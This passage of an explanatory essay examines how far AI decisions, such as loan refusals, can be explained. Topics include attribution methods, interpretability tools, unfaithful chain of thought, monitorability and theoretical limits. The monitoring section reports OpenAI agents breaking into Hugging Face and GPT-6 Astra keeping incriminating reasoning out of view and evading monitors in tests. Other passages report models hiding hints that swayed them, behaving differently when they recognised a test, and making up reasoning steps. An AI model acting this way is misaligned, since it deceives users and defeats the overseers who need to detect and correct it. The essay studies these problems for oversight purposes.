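The team then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. One test used a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven facts about a defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method ranked the facts partly in the reverse order of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because there were twenty facts to rank. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

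The methods sometimes agreed. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the applicant's debts, while a Shapley value compares her debts with other people's. Both can be correct, but if a letter calls debts "the main reason", she can't tell which of the two was measured.

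In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small to generalise from, but choosing by intuition is worrying because an engineer who did that with the atheism classifier would have rejected the explanation that exposed its flaw.

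Users could compare explanations by measuring how faithful they are to the model, but researchers have proposed many measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that this leaves users unsure how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make data scientists' work easier, though two methods can agree and both be wrong.

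### An impossibility theorem

One might hope that attributions at least tell the applicant roughly what would happen if she changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for SHAP and some similar methods there is no such guarantee. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that its numbers add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction for a set of comparison cases. Linear means that if the model is just a sum of separate curves, each feature's number depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.
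- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range she is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to judge whether slightly larger debts would raise or lower the predicted risk. Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct answer among models where the risk rises, and sensitivity the lowest chance among models where it falls. The theorem is that, for every rule for reading the numbers,

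specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee to beat it.

The proof works because Shapley values compare the applicant with other borrowers and therefore depend on the model's behaviour on inputs far from hers. For any attribution and any behaviour close to her inputs, the family contains a model with both. It therefore contains two models with identical attributions, where more debt raises her risk in one and lowers it in the other. The two lenders with the same Shapley values are a milder case of this.

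This result describes the worst case, and the network a lender trains may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions could show which direction to move a feature in, and whether they could show if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images.

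The test of direction may have been unfair to SHAP, because it took a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. An applicant with below-average debt therefore gets a negative value for debt even when more debt means more risk. A careful reader would allow for this, but the theorem would still apply, because it holds for every rule for interpreting attributions.

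Most attribution methods still correctly describe a linear model, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. For anything else, the researchers recommend stating the question exactly and running the model many times. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time for a single input. Exceeding 90% for ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials. A lender could run that many in an afternoon, but a loan applicant can't, because each trial would require a separate application.

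Another option is to give features that move together one combined number instead of separate ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to the whole group can succeed. The lender's letter would then give one figure for her debts and missed payments combined. That would be less specific, but it would not split the effect of their interaction arbitrarily.

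### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments on people have had mixed results. Ribeiro and his co-authors found that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Non-experts could also greatly improve a poor text classifier by telling it which words to ignore. However, Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that a supposedly interpretable model can make people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

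The favourable results concern people who were looking for faults in a model and could act on what they found, whereas a loan officer or judge has a single case to decide and little time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that a convincing explanation can lead such people to trust a bad prediction, or to think they understand a model when they don't. In one invented example, a judge rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record as the most important features, although the model had predicted a low risk of reoffending. In another, a credit officer gets SHAP values for twenty features, can't make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved his lending. These examples don't measure how often such errors happen, but both errors are easy to imagine with real attributions, since a feature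 can top the list even when the prediction is low.

### The provider selects the explanation

When methods disagree, the lender usually chooses which result to send. It also decides which method to run, how to fill in missing values and which of several counterfactuals to print. It may withhold a counterfactual because it would show competitors where the cut-off lies. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank truthfully telling a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she were a man. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations outright.

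A true explanation is therefore weak evidence that a lender deserves trust if the lender chose it from a set that nobody else saw. Requiring lenders to fix the method and its settings before seeing any cases would help. Sarpong and Commey have written a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report alongside their attributions, and a regulator could ask lenders for something similar. Cryptography may eventually let a lender prove that it ran the stated method correctly, but someone would still have to judge whether the method suited the purpose.

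Defenders of counterfactuals reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing how a model works. Wachter and her co-authors wanted counterfactuals to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. If the letter says that the applicant would have been approved with two missed payments instead of three, and she knows that she missed only two, she can dispute the record without knowing anything about the model.

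*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this defence for explanations used to change a decision. It examines when people who alter their records in response to an explanation end up worse off, counting the effort of the change. A simplified model such as LIME's can cause this by exaggerating the benefit. In the lender's example, the LIME coefficients imply that fixing both problems would cut the applicant's risk by 0.70, but the real cut is 0.60. If only the larger cut was worth the effort to her, she ends up worse off. A counterfactual that states both the change and the resulting prediction can't mislead her in this way.

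The result assumes that she either makes the whole recommended change or does nothing. A real applicant might pay off half of the debt specified in the letter, run out of money and be refused again. Even so, a counterfactual is the best of the three methods for someone who wants to know how to get a loan. It is much less useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because the lender can answer her with a true counterfactual about income. To test her suspicion, someone other than the lender would have to rerun her application and thousands of others with only the applicant's sex changed, and check for inputs that stand in for sex.

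## How far large language models can be explained

The claim that organisations already have the tools to explain their systems is weakest for large language models, which power chatbots. Suppose the lender gives such a model a letter in which the applicant says she missed three payments while in hospital, and the model rates her a poor risk. LIME or SHAP could estimate which words affected the rating, but would not show how the model used them. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

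### Why the weights tell an expert little

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to do arithmetic on these lists and adds the result back to them. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The model uses the final list to calculate a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next. The activations change with each letter the lender receives, while the weights stay the same.

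The basic unit within a layer is the neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs one number. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron connects to thousands of others and that most seem to perform many distinct functions, so an expert cannot simply label each neuron with one concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so few concepts have their own neuron.

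A toy layer with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. The activations for a letter that mentions one misfortune are:

| What the letter mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 1 | 0 |
| Divorce | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Job loss | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 has the value −0.5, the letter could be about divorce or job loss, so both neurons are needed to identify the concept. If the patterns add up, a letter that mentions all three misfortunes gives 0 and 0, the same as a letter that mentions none. This causes few errors as long as such letters are rare. An expert who looked up the weights of neuron 1 would find a mixture of all three concepts, and a real layer has thousands of neurons and far more concepts.

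### Splitting activity into features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a neural network. Its best-known tool for dealing with superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

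‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and no fᵢ is negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding and the second penalises activity in the list, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with a few entries. These entries are called features.

The toy layer's two neurons mix the concepts together, but three features, one for each concept, are enough to give values a person can read. Each feature multiplies the two neurons' values by the pattern for its concept, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a letter about divorce, the illness feature gets −0.5, which becomes 0. The divorce feature gets 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the job-loss feature gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which also becomes 0.

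The autoencoder does not name its features, so researchers read passages that activate a feature strongly and write a label that seems to fit. That label may be wrong for other passages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious problem that a feature can help rebuild the activations without being part of the model's own calculation. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

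### Tracing one answer

Knowing which features are active doesn't tell anyone how one led to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which they built as follows:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's neurons put out. Its features can then stand in for the neurons. Anthropic's version had 30 million of them.
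2. Run it on a single prompt. Copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original model, and add "error nodes" to make up any remaining difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the contributions as links in a graph.
4. Remove the weak links and group features with related meanings by hand.
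5. Return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin.

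The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. In the most persuasive test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered Sacramento. That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

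Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify and "satisfying" is their own judgement. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained reader usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph in outline, and more time for the tests. At that rate, a lender that sends 100,000 letters a year would need 100,000 to 200,000 hours of expert labour, most of it on letters for which the method would fail.

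Some of that labour could be automated. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post, describes software that groups features with little human help. On two prompts about capitals, the simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53. The score measures the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features instead of error nodes, so nearly half of the influence was still unexplained, even on easy prompts.

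An attribution graph is therefore better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If an auditor found features for religion in the graph for the applicant's letter, and suppressing them changed her rating, the lender would have to account for that. Finding none would be only weak evidence that religion had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits. They think their method would very likely miss the calculation that mattered, and that finding no problems should reduce suspicion of a model only slightly.

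### Lists of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a quicker way to look at a model's intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that the current activations make the model more likely to write, either next or later on. For each layer, the researchers calculate

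J = average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(activations at this layer)

The fraction measures how far each number in the last layer would move if a number in this one changed slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally does rather than what it does in one text. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens form the list. Once they have J for a layer, they can use it on any prompt without building a new graph.

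The lists sometimes contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done". For a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as staged. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that the test had otherwise missed.

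Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, though they discuss extensions to phrases, and its readings for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the part that the lens reads. When that part is suppressed, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it does worse at more complex reasoning. If the lender's model marked people down for their surnames through some routine association, the word "surname" might never appear in the list.

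The lens also differs from an attribution graph in showing which concepts are available at a given point, but not how they produced the answer. The lens's successes therefore don't show that the 2025 figure of a quarter has risen.

### Language models built to be readable

Two companies have tried Rudin's approach on language models, and they have made different parts of the model readable.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

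The team set these sparse models twenty simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one with every other part frozen at its average activity. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this had 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. The model does badly at the task if this circuit is removed. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

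The researchers used their explanation of a circuit for closing lists to predict a mistake by the model. Python puts lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a closing bracket, and it did. Few explanations of larger models have led to correct predictions of this kind.

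Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They have struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though they had picked ones that looked simple. OpenAI adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

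Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is far larger, with 8 billion weights. It leaves most of the network alone and makes the last step readable. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model rewrites its final activations as a combination of about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in the training data, about 100,000 more that the model learned by itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible token is then a sum:

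score = Σ (activity of concept × its weight for that token) + remainder

This resembles the additive models that lenders can use for data in tables, with concepts in place of income and debts. Staff can see exactly how much each concept added to a word's score and reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

Building concepts into a model seems to reduce its ability only modestly. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, report that their model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also trained a series of models across a thousandfold range of computing power. The loss in performance from adding concepts stayed roughly constant as the models grew, and the models' internal representations lined up better with the labelled concepts. These are the company's own measurements,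 and even Steerling-8B is small by commercial standards.

How much the concepts explain is less clear. Guide Labs says that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token's score, but this figure includes the 100,000 concepts that nobody labelled in advance. An ordinary deep network also determines which concepts are active. If the applicant's letter activated "financial distress", the lender could show precisely how that concept lowered her rating, but not why a stay in hospital had activated it. Rudin's bird-identifying networks have the same limitation.

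A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* similarly objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The sum partly resolves this concern, because changing a concept's activity necessarily changes the scores. But it doesn't guarantee that a concept labelled "financial distress" represents only that inside the model. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting its labelled concepts in text, which is good evidence that the labels usually fit.

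### Chain of thought as an explanation

Many recent models, including the largest, write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer. The model generates this chain of thought in the same way as any other text, so it is not guaranteed to describe what determined the answer. A lender might copy it into a refusal letter because it is readily available and easy to read, but the letter could then give the wrong reasons for the decision.

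Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. One kind of hint was a statement that the user favours a particular answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Young's software checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

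In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran the original version of this test on two models. When a hint had swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Among the models Young tested, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size mattered less than the developer and the training method. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints about the user's preference.

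The newer figures look better, but they don't reliably measure progress because most of the models are different and the results depend on who or what judges the text. When Young had three automatic methods classify the same 10,276 cases, the highest and lowest overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, the difference matters to the applicant if the company withholds the reasoning text from users.

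Even a score of 90% would leave much unknown about how reliably a model discloses what influences its answers, because the test covers only influences that researchers planted. A model might reliably mention a hint about the user's opinion but never mention the applicant's surname. Disclosure rates can also vary greatly with the kind of influence. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

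Attribution graphs can sometimes reveal an unfaithful chain of thought without a planted hint to compare against. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the written steps looked like ordinary working.

### Monitoring, and GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought may help an overseer detect misconduct by a model even if it is useless to the applicant as an explanation. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for whether an overseer can tell from the text that a model is doing something it shouldn't. The text need not describe the whole calculation, as long as signs of misconduct tend to appear in it.

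They did show up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who led an outside investigation for the nonprofit Redwood Research, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

This source of evidence has since become less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes escaped detection in tests that instructed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more technical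 document in which OpenAI describes the decrease as substantial and present across most output lengths.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. This is reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but less so about whether OpenAI would notice if that behaviour changed. OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. It has said it won't accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit, but Gizmodo notes that it did not explain how it would define that limit.

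Whether this opacity is a choice depends partly on what caused the decline. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with recurrent depth, a technique that can improve a model while obscuring its reasoning. It passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence, not to changes in its architecture. The public evidence doesn't settle the cause. If The Information is right and the technique contributed, OpenAI gave up some legibility for performance, much as a lender does when it picks a neural network over a scoring card. If Korbak is right, any company that builds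 a model this capable may face the same problem.

### What researchers expect from interpretability

Amodei is among the optimists. In the 2025 essay in which he admitted how little developers understand, he also said that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for a complete mechanistic account is misguided, because systems this complex are unlikely to reduce to anything a person could grasp. They would rather study the large-scale patterns in a model's activity, as a meteorologist studies weather without following each molecule. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have settled on partial, practical goals. They start from a particular safety problem and judge a method by whether it helps solve it.

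Researchers who have studied the models in detail provide some of the best support for Hendrycks and Hiscott. Lindsey and colleagues found that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even on optimistic assumptions, their circuits for complicated behaviour would be extremely large, and people might need other AI systems to understand them.

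An auditor rarely needs a complete explanation of a model. The Texas and California swap settled whether Haiku had taken an intermediate step, although nearly everything else about the model remained unknown. The Jacobian lens detected signs of bad intentions in models that researchers had trained to have them. Amodei's goal of detecting problems is also much more modest than explaining every output, but it would still require methods that rarely miss a problem. By their developers' own assessment, the attribution graphs of 2025 fell far short of that standard.

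The practical approach fits this evidence best. Gao and colleagues also lean towards it. They suggest training a sparse model to match a leading model's behaviour in a narrow area, such as deception or the refusal of requests, rather than trying to explain the whole model. In early results for simpler behaviour, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, changed the value in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change across. The ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

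Hendrycks and Hiscott may still be proved right if the most important behaviour has no compact mechanism. Nobody has shown that deception or prejudice in a large model works through a handful of connections, as closing a quotation does in a small one. For now, a lender is telling the truth if it says it can't fully explain why its language model marked down the applicant's letter. But the lender chose to have a language model judge the letter, when it could have asked about time in hospital on the form.

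## What cannot be fully explained, and what can be known regardless

Some obstacles to explaining language models may shrink as attribution graphs and other methods improve. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose models, but that finding covered only the methods of the time. A mathematical proof of a limit also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved several limits on explanation and trust since 2025, but these rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

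### Short explanations of complex models

A readable explanation of a large network has to be much simpler than the network. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, works out what that simplicity costs. Rao treats the explanation as a second model. Given an application, it also produces a score, so anyone can check whether the two agree. The complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose an explanation g is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant c:

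K(g) < K(f) − c

Rao proves that g must then differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest program for f. This result applies to every kind of explanation, whereas the theorem on feature attribution covers SHAP and similar methods.

The number of weights doesn't determine how complex a model is in this sense. A network with a billion weights that had learned only the lender's two-input formula could be completely explained in one line. But a model with just twenty yes-or-no inputs can receive 2^20 different applications, or about a million. If its answers follow no pattern, a complete description needs about a million bits, and a page of 3,000 characters holds only about 24,000 bits.

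The theorem also does not determine how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. For example, a model might follow the two-input formula on all but 10,000 arbitrary records out of a billion possible ones. These exceptions make the model complex, so the formula can't explain it perfectly, but the formula is wrong for only one record in 100,000.

Rao goes further and claims that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof doesn't quite support this. It shows that the error is above zero, and Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex. But the bound behind that step doesn't grow with complexity, and it concerns only the single worst input. Rao's practical advice is more convincing. A rule that requires "full explainability" without stating a tolerable error cannot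 be met when the model is complex. A workable rule would state the purpose, the relevant inputs and the largest acceptable error. An explanation can be simpler if it only has to hold for applicants similar to the woman with three missed payments, rather than for everybody.

A lender could try to avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model that performs equally well, as Rudin recommends. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this is impossible for some tasks. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

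surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output

with everything in bits and averaged over cases. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right output, so a good model has little of it. The complexity of the right output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer recalculate the model's probabilities, and a code about as long as the surprise then picks out the right output. Together they form a program for that output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest one.

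How much this matters depends on the task. For a loan, the right output is either approval or refusal, which takes about one bit to specify, so the inequality sets no meaningful limit. If a chatbot writes a letter of 3,000 characters, a program can produce the letter by containing a copy of it, so the theorem can't require an explanation of that one output to be much longer than the letter. A person can still read an explanation of that length. The limit matters more for systems that produce long programs or detailed images.

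Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex the right outputs are in practice. They infer that this complexity is high from the poor performance of text generation before large language models. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. That is sensible for language models, but "always" is too strong, because a lender that uses a scorecard can explain it completely.

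### Explanation as a search for common ground

A person may not understand an explanation even when it is complete and honest. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) describes explaining as finding a concept that both sides know and linking the new one to it. In its example, an expert explains a refused loan using feature importance scores, which mean nothing to the applicant. The expert could have started from ordinary credit factors, which she does understand.

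In their model, the explainer knows N_R concepts, and the listener shares N_K of them. The explainer doesn't know which ones, and tries them one at a time until one works. The expected number of attempts is

N_R ÷ (N_K + 1)

Suppose an explainer knows 300 concepts and tries them in random order until one is familiar to the listener. If the listener shares 2 of them, this takes about 100 attempts on average, and if the listener shares 29, it takes about 10. More expertise therefore makes explanation slower unless the listener's knowledge grows too.

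Both sides may reasonably give up before they succeed. Suppose understanding the refusal is worth $100 to the applicant and each attempt costs her $30 of her time. She doesn't know how much she and the expert have in common, so she treats every possible amount as equally likely. The first attempt has a one-in-two chance of working and an expected value of $50. If it fails, she lowers her estimate of what they share, and the chance falls to about one in three, worth $33. After a second failure it is about one in four, worth $25. That is less than the $30 cost, so she stops, even though they may have dozens of concepts in common.

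Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust complex AI systems to some extent. Their model gives a reason why explanations often fail, but it doesn't show that they must. Some of its assumptions favour explanation. Everyone is honest, every concept in the explainer's head connects to every other, and the listener accepts any valid chain of reasoning, however long. But the model also assumes that the explainer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. A good teacher asks what the student already knows, and a chatbot can do the same. A lender can also spend months testing one clear letter and then send it to thousands of people, so finding a good explanation takes little work per applicant.

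Truong and colleagues suggest basing trust on a system's track record instead of on explanations. People trust calculators because they have long given correct answers, and an AI system could earn a similar reputation for a particular kind of work. They note that this favours specialised systems, since a good record of scoring loans isn't evidence that a system gives good medical advice. They also warn that plausible but false explanations from a language model may make people less likely to demand real ones.

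### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

A system with a perfect record might not need to explain itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
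- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a computer program that refers to the system. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs eventually stop or run for ever. In the simplest case, A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program G that runs A to check whether G itself stops. If A answers that G stops, G runs for ever. If A gives any other answer, or declines to answer, G stops at once.

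If A answered that G stops, it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument to prove that G stops, but A can't reach that conclusion. The result requires trust as well as accuracy because someone who wasn't sure that A is accurate couldn't complete the proof.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's 1930s proofs of limits on mathematics and computing. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because the retrained system has its own G. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to systems that answer partly at random. They also cover systems whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones. Any such system that always finishes will decline to answer for some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

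These definitions are much stricter than ordinary usage. A lender would accept a model that was wrong once in a thousand applications, and patients trust doctors who sometimes make mistakes. A system that solved every known problem in mathematics but failed on G would not count as human-level. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for accurate and "general" for human-level, which made the result sound broader. The result also doesn't place people above machines in general. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could prove that G stops, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

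The result rules out a system that people can rely on never to be wrong and that also matches them on every problem. The paper describes this as a worst-case result and acknowledges that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result has no practical bearing on a loan model, because loan applicants are not programs that consult the model about themselves. It is a little more relevant to AI systems that check software, which might one day have to check programs that call them.

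### When measures of fairness conflict

A loan model can also fall short of "fully trustworthy" because some of the qualities people want from it are arithmetically incompatible. Suppose the lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 300 | 180 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
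| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

The model performs equally well for both groups on two measures. It misses 40% of the future defaulters in each group, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.4. In each group, 60% of the people it refuses would have defaulted, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6. But a creditworthy applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one from group B.

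The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this in 2017. If p is the share of a group that would default, the false positive rate is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the same PPV and FNR in both groups, the false positive rate depends only on p. It is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. The two rates can be equal only if the groups default equally often, or if the model never refuses anyone who would have repaid.

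A lender that wants equal false positive rates has to give up one of the other equalities, and mathematics can't determine which equality matters most. The lender could raise group B's rate to 40% by refusing another 160 creditworthy people, but that would help nobody. It could lower group A's rate by approving more people from that group, but without a better model some of them would default, and the model would then miss a larger share of defaulters in group A than in group B.

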